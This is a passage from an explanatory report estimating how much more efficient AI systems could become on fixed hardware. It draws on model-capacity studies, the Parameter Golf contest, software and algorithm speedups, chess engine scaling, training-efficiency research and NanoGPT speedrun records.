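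These figures give a rough minimum size for a model that holds a given body of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together have 20.5 billion words but contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per weight, that takes 7 billion weights. The file is 7 gigabytes if each weight has 8 bits, a format that did not reduce capacity in their tests. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, so the same knowledge would need 20 billion weights and 10 gigabytes. The knowledge alone would fit in 1.75 gigabytes, so even perfect storage could shrink the 8-bit model only by a factor of four.

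The estimate of 14 billion bits is the weakest part of this calculation, since it allows only two-thirds of a bit per word. In 2024 Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion weights. Basareh and colleagues suspect they trained their models too briefly to reach full capacity. Even so, the gap between 7 billion and 1,000 billion weights shows how much the answer depends on which facts the system is supposed to know.

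### Looking things up

A general intelligence would not have to store all of this in its weights. It could keep an encyclopedia on disk and look things up. The facts would still take up space, but disk space is cheap, and the system would read only the pages it needs, whereas an ordinary model uses all its weights for every word. This method already works. Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models were unreliable when answering questions about obscure subjects from memory and did better when they could look the answers up. RETRO, a DeepMind system, drew on a database of trillions of tokens.

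It is unclear how much knowledge would have to stay in the weights. A system must know enough to notice that it is missing something, search for the right thing and understand what it finds. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes small, heavily compressed models that still wrote rare words they could no longer define. Such a model could use a term fluently with nothing prompting it to check the meaning. Looking up facts one at a time also makes it harder to notice connections between them, which is often how scientists get ideas.

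### Parameter Golf

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public contest, Parameter Golf, to see how good a very small model could be. The code and compressed weights together could take up at most 16 megabytes, and training could last at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Sixteen megabytes is 128 million bits, less than 1% of the estimated knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks. Storing facts could not help contestants much, so the contest mainly tested how compactly a model could capture the patterns of language.

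The score was the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. A model that has learned nothing scores 8, and OpenAI's starting program scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed about 2,000 entries from the six-week contest. The best verified score by the deadline was 1.058, which is 13.6% lower than the starting program's.

Most of that improvement came early. The record fell by 0.105 in the first five days, 0.055 in the next 30, and only 0.006 in the last eight. One of the first gains required no change to the model. The starting program had cut the test text into separate blocks, so the model had almost no context for the first words of each block. Overlapping the blocks improved the score by 0.032 but took 16 times as much computation during the test. Contestants also stored each weight in 6 bits instead of 8, which freed about 4 megabytes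 for widening the layers and adding two more. Using only 1 or 2 bits lost more accuracy than the extra space gained.

The next gains took more work. Contestants enlarged the vocabulary from 1,024 word pieces to 8,192, so that each prediction covered an average of 3.7 bytes of text instead of 2.4. They also ran some layers more than once, and later entries got 17 layers of computation from 11 stored layers. In the final days, the top entries adjusted their weights during the test, using text they had already been scored on. The most elaborate version lowered the record from 1.061 to 1.058. Several of these techniques save space by using more computation, so the winning models were small for their ability, but the computation needed to run them was not especially low.

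It is hard to say how much each technique contributed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries that used a technique with those of entries that did not. Entries with 6-bit weights scored 0.130 better, and those with a better file compressor scored 0.149 better. Together, these differences exceed the contest's entire improvement of 0.166. The comparison mostly reflects timing, because late entries included everything that had worked before. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, nearly all the differences shrank to about zero or turned slightly negative.

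One technique that still looked valuable among these strong entries was blending in an n-gram model, which counts what has tended to follow the last few words. It was associated with an improvement of 0.080, but this figure is probably too high. A blog post, also titled *Parameter Golf*, explains that some n-gram entries used the word they were supposed to predict. Entries using PPM, a related method, assigned probabilities that added up to more than 1, and PPM gave no gain once contestants did the calculation correctly. The post puts the faulty PPM scores between 0.8 and 1.0, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded only scores below 0.9, so errors of this kind may remain in their data. The verified record also fell by only 0.006 in the phase when n-gram blending spread. The winning entry included a corrected n-gram component, but its effect must have been small.

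The results suggest that a first working program contains some large inefficiencies that are easy to remove, and that later progress comes from many small gains that partly overlap. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that OpenAI's starting program was deliberately naive, which exaggerates the early gains. But 13.6% understates the progress, because no program could predict text perfectly. If the lowest possible error were 0.7 bits per byte, a figure chosen only for illustration, the contestants would have removed about a third of the avoidable error.

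The slowdown may also be partly due to how people searched. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the vast majority of contestants used AI coding agents, and that many entries were small changes to the current leaders. Agents sometimes copied invalid methods from one another. A search like this can exhaust the improvements close to one design without revealing much about very different designs. The contest also provides little evidence about general intelligence at this size. Neither the starting model nor one close to the record could multiply 15 by 13.

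### How fast models are shrinking

Among larger models, the size needed for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Han, Liu and Sun, 2024) measures this with capability density. If a model with 2 billion weights performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. The paper found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model could match the ability of one from a year earlier at about a twelfth of the size.

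That rate is probably too high as a measure of real ability. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) also finds that ever smaller models reach fixed benchmark scores, but warns that many people suspect developers of tuning models to the tests. Bojie Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, whereas a doubling every 3.3 months would give more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, though it too thought that tuning to benchmarks might hide a longer lag.

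Developers have found ways to fit more skill into the same number of weights, but not noticeably more facts. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research topics of little-known scientists, and compared 100 open models with known release dates. At a given size, the share of correct answers rose by 0.0013 per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The doubling of density would have implied a rise of 0.0129. This result agrees with the storage experiments.

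Some of the reduction in size also requires extra training, because developers either train small models for longer or have them imitate larger ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using these methods to run a model with a tenth of the computation takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computation in training.

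## How much faster ordinary software gets when it is rewritten

Rewriting a program can make it tens of thousands of times faster if it was slow enough to begin with. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed this in *There's plenty of room at the Top* with a simple task, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices (grids of numbers). They started with plain Python and improved the program in six steps, all on the same machine, which had 18 Intel cores according to Hennessey (2020). The table gives the speeds as Intel (2020) reproduced them in a talk.

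| Version | Speed relative to Python | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | |
| Java | 11 | 11 |
| C | 47 | 4 |
| Work shared among the cores | 366 | 8 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 6,727 | 18 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 23,224 | 3.5 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 62,806 | 2.7 |

Python is slow because it works out what kind of object a variable holds every time it uses that variable. C avoids this because a compiler translates the whole program into the processor's instructions before it runs. Sharing the work uses the other 17 cores. Dividing the matrices into blocks helps because a processor does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from main memory. The processor keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast memory called the cache, and it can use a block that fits there many times before fetching anything else. Vector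 instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

All seven versions use the schoolbook method and do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, so rewriting saves no FLOP. The whole gain comes from the machine doing that arithmetic faster.

Tao Schardl (2023), one of Leiserson's co-authors, went through a similar series in the lecture *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*. His Python version took almost six hours and his best version 0.39 seconds, a gain of about 53,000 times. He included two steps that are not in the table. Changing the order of the loops made the C program 6.5 times as fast, and turning on the compiler's optimisation settings made it another 3.3 times as fast. The gain from a technique depends on which changes the programmer has already made. Dividing the matrices into blocks, a later step, made Schardl's program only 2.3 times as fast, compared with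 18 times in the table, probably because the new loop order had already removed much of the waiting for memory.

Schardl's final version ran at 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so no program that does the same arithmetic could be more than 2.4 times as fast. Intel's matrix library took about 0.30 seconds when called repeatedly. A programmer who had started with that library could not have doubled its speed.

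Most programmers do start with such a library. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* compares NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, with three plain Python loops on matrices of 1,000 by 1,000. NumPy took about 40 milliseconds and the loops took over two minutes, more than 3,000 times as long. The very large speedup reported for matrix multiplication is therefore measured against a program that nobody who cared about speed would use.

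Optimized code can fall well short of peak speed again when it moves to new hardware. Schardl ran the code on a newer machine with 48 cores and wider vector instructions, where it took about 0.12 seconds, faster than before but only about a quarter of the new machine's peak. After he rewrote the innermost part by hand for the new chip, it took 0.052 seconds, or 58% of peak. This was faster than Intel's library, though Intel's was still faster when run on only 24 of the cores.

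### Code that experts had already tuned

Google's data centres better show how much room for improvement remains after experts have optimised the code. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are then changed further. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports its results on code that Google depends on.

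One task was to decide which machine should run each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long for choosing machines. After Google adopted it across all its data centres, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also improved a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model. It found better rules for choosing the size of the blocks that the matrices are split into. These rules made the routine 23% faster on average than the ones experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version couldn't have saved more than that. Speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than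 that part takes, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine for another core operation in language models, by 32%, although a compiler had already heavily optimised the code. The savings in labour were larger than those in computation. Tuning the Gemini routine took days instead of months, which matters whenever a new chip requires retuning.

Some of the newer results are bigger. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both training and running models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. Gains were smaller on code that had been tuned for longer. Google's Spanner database now writes 20% less data to storage for each request, and FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%. Google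 Cloud quotes FM Logistic's chief information officer as saying that the earlier routes were already highly optimised.

Klarna and Schrödinger presumably gained more because their starting code had more waste in it, though Google DeepMind doesn't describe that code. Google DeepMind is also advertising a product, so the results it reports are probably among its best. They still fit the pattern in the matrix example, where each step towards the hardware's peak left less to gain.

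### Better algorithms

A better algorithm reduces the number of steps, and the benefit usually grows with the size of the problem. One example is finding the stretch of adjacent numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method, from 1977, checks every possible stretch and takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 Jay Kadane had found one that takes about n steps. For a million numbers, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need 32 years with the obvious method and a thousandth of a second with Kadane's. If a programmer made the obvious method 60,000 times as fast through better code alone, it would still take more than four hours.

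Algorithms for few problems have improved this much. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the exact methods for one problem. It calculated how many steps the first and best methods in each family would take, converted the ratio into a yearly rate of improvement, and compared that rate with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017. For problems with a thousand items, 18% of the families had improved faster than processors, rising to 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6% a year at a thousand items and 28% a year at a billion.

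Families varied hugely around these averages. Just under half had hardly improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Because families vary so much, a figure based on six areas depends heavily on which six the researcher picks.

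Some families of algorithms have stopped improving because the best one has reached a proven lower bound, a number of steps that no algorithm can beat. Sorting by comparing pairs of items is the standard example. A list of 1,000 items can be in 1,000! different orders, and each comparison can at best rule out half of the orders that remain. Even an ideal method therefore needs about 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Mergesort, a common textbook method, never needs more than 8,977, so no method of this kind can lower that maximum by more than about 5%.

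Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked for lower bounds for the same 113 families. In 64% of them, the running time of the best algorithm grows no faster than the lower bound, and in another 15% the gap is small. Liu suggests this is one reason progress has slowed. A third of the known families improved in the 1970s, but 7% did in the 2010s.

About 15% of the bounds depend on unproven conjectures. One of these bounds concerns edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another, which biologists use to compare genomes. In 2015 researchers proved that the existing method is essentially the best possible if a widely held conjecture is true. MIT News reported that a computer using this method would need 1,000 years to compare two human genomes exhaustively.

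Liu's survey uses "optimal" without regard to constant multipliers, so the plain Python program for multiplying matrices counts as no worse than the version that runs 63,000 times as fast. The term also covers only exact answers in the worst case. Liu counts the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, as optimal because every exact method probably takes exponential time. Delivery companies can use a very good route even if it isn't the shortest. Neural networks also give approximate answers, and their problems are rarely the worst case, so few of these bounds limit them.

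### When a faster algorithm doesn't pay

For matrix multiplication, Liu found only the trivial lower bound, that a program has to read all the numbers. The schoolbook method takes n³ steps for matrices with n rows, but in theory far fewer could be enough. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method whose number of steps grows as n^2.376. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, no one has ever implemented it or its successors.

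The reason is a huge constant multiplier. If it were, for illustration, a million times that of the schoolbook method, the newer method would be faster only on matrices with more than about four billion rows, and storing one such matrix would take over 100 million terabytes. Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems has the same weakness, but far worse.

Such cases seem to be unusual. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps, including constants, in 65% of their algorithm families, and the gains there were nearly the same as without the constants. They caution that constants may be worse in the remaining families, because complicated algorithms are also harder to count.

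Using fewer multiplications sometimes makes matrix multiplication faster. Volker Strassen's 1969 method replaces eight multiplications of blocks with seven but needs more additions, and engineers have used such methods to multiply moderately sized matrices faster than Intel's library does. Strassen's method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48, the first improvement in 56 years that works for both ordinary and complex numbers. But its method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications. For the ordinary numbers in a neural network, this would add more work than it saves.

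Counting arithmetic also leaves out the time spent moving data. The lecture *Memory hierarchies* (Vuduc, 2009) explains a lower bound that Hong and Kung proved in 1981. If the cache holds Z numbers, any program that multiplies two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method must move at least on the order of n³/√Z numbers between the cache and main memory. Quadrupling the cache therefore only halves this minimum. Programs that divide the matrices into blocks already match the bound to within a constant factor.

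Even reducing memory traffic doesn't always make a program faster. Schardl tried a version of his program that loaded numbers from the cache half as often as his best one, by rearranging numbers it had already loaded. It took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052, because the rearranging used a processor unit that was also needed for arithmetic. He thought the next generation of chips might reverse the result.

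### New chess programs on old computers

Elo ratings measure old and new chess software on the same scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about three-quarters of the points in a match. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how small a computer could have done this with modern software.

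Hippke ran Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and limited the number of positions it could examine. He first used general measures of processor speed to estimate that it would have matched Kasparov on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer chip from 1994, and put the advantage of modern software at two to three orders of magnitude of computation. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish on old processors, which moved the date of the match with Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their day didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software would have brought it forward by about ten years.

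The date is uncertain by a few years. One of the processors on Hippke's list, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, examined 6,200 positions a second. In the 22.5 seconds per move that his calculation allowed, it would examine about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of nearly 2,980 in his tests. Those ratings came from matches between faster and slower copies of Stockfish. Such matches tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish may be stronger on slow machines than its ratings there imply. But the copies also had more memory than old computers did.

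Stockfish's strength depends much less on computation when computation is plentiful. At 17.5 million positions per move, its rating was 3,302, and halving the number of positions lowered it by 14 points. At 8,500 positions, another halving lowered it by 335 points. Hippke doubts that better software could ever reduce the computation needed on a very slow machine by more than three orders of magnitude. The best algorithm also depends on the hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium.

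In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is five doublings in eight years. Over the same period, a good home processor became eight times as fast at running Stockfish, which is three doublings.

Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. The total improvement between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests against earlier versions. Hardware therefore accounts for 30 to 50% of the progress and software for 50 to 70%. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, and the shares might differ in longer ones.

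### A general intelligence built on tuned code

A first general intelligence built like today's language models would spend most of its computation on matrix multiplications, using routines that specialists have tuned for years, so the starting program would already have nearly all of the 63,000-fold gain. If its chips ran at 40 to 60% of their peak, like Schardl's best versions, better code for the same arithmetic could make the program at most about two and a half times as fast. The data centre described earlier could then run at most 250 copies instead of 100. Google's results suggest that most single improvements would be far smaller. Better code could gain more in a system spread over thousands of chips, which might run further below its peak because the chips have to wait for data from one another.

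Larger gains would have to come from needing fewer multiplications. Stockfish was already among the best chess programs in 2013, and its developers still found a 32-fold gain, partly by introducing a neural network to judge positions. A general intelligence might have more room for improvement, since its designers could change both how it learns and what it computes. Mathematicians can prove lower bounds on the computation needed for sorting because the task has an exact definition, but no one has such a bound for doing research as well as a competent scientist. A system could therefore use its chips almost perfectly while most of its arithmetic was unnecessary.

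## How much AI training has gained from better algorithms and data

Developers have already removed a lot of unnecessary arithmetic from the training of language models. To measure how much, researchers compare the computation that an old and a new training method need to reach the same result. They can train models of several sizes with each method and plot each model's loss against the FLOP used to train it, which gives a falling curve for each method. If the old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10^20 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2 × 10^19, the new method is five times as efficient at that loss.

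This efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and it can vary along them. On a logarithmic computation axis, parallel curves mean that the new method saves the same fraction of computation for small and large models. If the new curve is steeper, the fraction saved grows with the amount of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore define the gain as a function f, such that the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to reach the loss that the old method reaches with C FLOP. Most earlier estimates were based on a constant f.

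### Estimates from published models

Few researchers can afford to train large models with outdated methods just for comparison, so most estimates rely on models that developers have already released. One approach tracks how the computation needed to reach a chosen level of performance falls over time. Usually only a few models are near any given level, so one odd pair can distort the result. In an extreme example from Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

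The other approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on standard collections of text. They started from a widely used formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, the lowest that any model could reach, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each weight and each token became more effective at a steady yearly rate, and calculated the rates that best fitted the data. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023. Physical computation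 grew about a millionfold over the same period.

No comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times, so the larger figure depends on the equation. The equation also uses one level of software quality for all developers in a given year. In reality, methods differ, and the developers with the most computation may also have the best ones, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho accepts in his review that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than one of his own estimates.

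The published estimates in the review range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over three years, the low end of that range would bring an 8-fold gain and the high end a 125,000-fold gain. Ho's guess also includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a system that reasons at length. Developers publish little about how much computation post-training takes, so its rate is especially uncertain.

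A more direct comparison supports a rate near the lower half of Ho's range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same amount of training computation as GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this a gain of two to five times a year. Tuning to the tests may exaggerate the gain, as with the shrinking of models.

### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

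If training really became 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to find the changes responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them with ablation experiments, which replace one modern component of a model with an older version and measure how much more computation the model then needs. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million weights; transformers are the kind of network behind current language models.

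The individual gains were small:

- Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network, instead of afterwards, improved efficiency by 87%.
- AdamW, a method for adjusting weights, was 87% more efficient than the simpler method it replaced.
- A newer way of representing the positions of words improved efficiency by 44%.
- A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, added 17%.
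- Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies during training made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components together, the fitted curves showed a difference of only 1.33 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.43 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Reverting components one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each improvement contributed.

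Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a summary of it forward, while a transformer can compare each word directly with the words before it. They trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a curve to each.

| Computation used by the transformer | How many times as much an LSTM needs | Basis |
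|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 FLOP | 6.28 | Measured |
| About 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | Measured |
| About 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 | Extrapolated |

They took 1.9 as the irreducible loss for both designs. The rest of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the computation. This small difference in exponents means that every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The four smaller changes hardly affected the exponent, so their combined benefit was about the same at every scale in the experiments.

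The other large gain came from better balancing model size and the amount of training text. A recipe that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most additional computation into larger models. The Chinchilla recipe of 2022, the source of the standard 20 tokens per weight, increases the amount of text in proportion to model size. The two recipes perform almost equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the difference grows at larger scales, and at 2 × 10^23 FLOP the Chinchilla recipe is nearly ten times as efficient.

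Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23 times a year. This includes a factor of about two from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their estimate rises to 21,400 times at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the scale they assign to 2025. Replacing LSTMs with transformers and correcting the balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text account for 91% of the larger gain, counted in orders of magnitude.

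### Five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments

No one has trained an LSTM at a scale comparable to that of these later models. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so an estimate at 10^23 extends the curves over five orders of magnitude, and a small error in their slopes changes the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The estimated gap, originally 3,360 times, then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

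The curves might also bend. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues had little published work on scaling LSTMs to draw on. Better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper and the gap smaller. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale therefore seems more secure than any estimate of how large that advantage has become.

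This growth makes it easy to mistake an increase in computation for progress in software. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of transformers, each with more computation than the last, without changing the design. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at a constant factor of two, the benefit of mixture of experts, when measured against an ordinary transformer.

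In the data centre described earlier, this source of apparent progress would stop, because the 10,000 chips can perform at most about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. The first general intelligence would already have the full benefit of its design at that scale, so training a second one of the same design would gain nothing. The engineers would need a new idea to improve on it. A design that improved on the transformer's scaling as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's would help enormously, and they could use it at once because they already have the chips.

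Finding such a design could be difficult, however, because tests on small models may not reveal its value. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer's advantage was only about sixfold. Conversely, Ho's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a figure closer to what fixed hardware would allow. At about 10^18 FLOP, the earlier experiments imply a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about five years. The figure reflects small models and the pace of human researchers, and it excludes gains from better data. Automated researchers might work much faster, but they could not count on the growth in computation that helped the field in those years.

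### Better data

Estimates from published models cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. A new model may match an older one with less training because its algorithm learns more from each page or because the pages are more useful to learn from. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text accounts for most of the gain. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add synthetic data written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, such as the spread of the Muon optimizer and changes to the attention mechanism in DeepSeek's models.

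In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better model designs with those from better data. They took model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained many combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest was built using a classifier trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Switching from the oldest text to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for the same switch in model design.

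Multiplying these two gains would give a 44-fold gain in efficiency. But when Patel and Han changed both the design and the text, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. The separate gains seem to overlap, much as in the ablation experiments.

The result may apply less to large models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design also helped keep large training runs stable or fit them on the available machines, and these benefits do not appear as efficiency gains in a small experiment. The tests may also happen to resemble the kind of text selected for the newer collections. The Pile, a collection from the period, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because its scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code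 were of little use for the test questions.

Gundlach also doubts that most progress came from data. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens, while OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had repeated a small collection many times, and Karpathy used fresh text, in an amount better suited to the model's size. Gundlach estimates that the quality of the text contributed a factor of two to four, and that some of the remaining gain came from using the text better.

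With fixed hardware, improvements to data would be easier to make than improvements that need larger training runs. Ho notes that models improved considerably over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Patel and Han, pointed out that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying different selections of text and measuring the results. But the supply of text to select from is limited. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are subsets of the same archive of web pages, and at some point little poor text is left to remove. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend the supply, which remains an open question.

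### Whether a larger teacher counts

Some of the largest gains come from distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, a language model called BERT, with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training computation. Researchers who measure efficiency usually count only the student's training, so they would record a gain of more than 30 times. If they included the teacher's training, the first student would require 103% of the computation used for BERT, so there would be no saving. If twenty students learned from the same teacher, each would account for 8%, which is its own 3% plus a twentieth of the teacher's training.

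Such gains count towards how much more efficiently a general intelligence could run. The first one in the data centre would already exist, so its successors could learn from it without anyone having to train it again.

The same gains are a poor guide to how much more capable the best version could be. Ho points out that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less computation but does not show how to reach higher ones with the same 10^25 FLOP. Synthetic data can help a model reach higher abilities when something other than the teacher checks the data. A model might write a hundred solutions to a programming problem, and its successor could train on only those that pass a test. The computation used to write the ninety-odd failures is then part of the training computation, though published estimates rarely include it.

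### Speedruns as a controlled test

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids most of these difficulties because the chips, the text and the required loss stay the same. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The records together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came from existing ideas. Those taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, and adapted ideas contributed another factor of 3.0. Ideas invented during the contest contributed a factor of 1.6.

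Since the early contestants were mainly catching up with published research, Gundlach treats the gain as seven years of progress since GPT-2 in 2019, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. This nearly matches the rate from the experiments at 10^18 FLOP, though he calls the closeness of the match suspicious. He also used AI models to estimate how much arithmetic each entry did. The starting program already used the chips efficiently, and he found that faster use of them contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The rest of the gain came from doing fewer operations.

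By summer 2026, further progress seemed expensive. METR (2026) estimated in July that each additional 1% speedup cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the time takes about 70 such speedups, which would cost $175,000 if the cost of each stays constant.

Then in October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. This made training six times as fast, a larger speedup than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined, and brought the total speedup since the 45-minute program to about 400 times. The method gives the model hints from n-gram statistics, which had gained little in Parameter Golf. A large model learns early in its training which words tend to follow which, so the hints may save it a much smaller fraction of the work. Even so, the long run of small improvements before this had given no sign that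 a sixfold gain was still available.

A second contest has produced a similar total gain on a different task. Contestants in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* use a single graphics chip to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They have cut the training time 81-fold, from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. The record entry also needs 22 times fewer synthetic datasets, so much of the gain came from learning the same skill from fewer examples.

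### What automated researchers have added

The four speedrun records that METR credited partly to AI agents were modest. One agent improved how the program used memory. Another, called Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the program's settings, which people had missed for months. METR did not consider any of the four ideas deep, but found them similar to many recent human contributions. Nobody has published how many attempts failed first or how much guidance people gave the agents. In June 2026 an automated system from the company Recursive took the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post on Backlist (2026).

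Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run larger experiments on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change how the program adjusts its weights and a few other settings, but not the model's design. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks in May, carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

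That is a reduction of 2%, and the agents had concentrated on ideas from existing entries. Prime Intellect later tested 18 models in 153 runs, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the claimed human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. The leading agents mostly arrived at known techniques.

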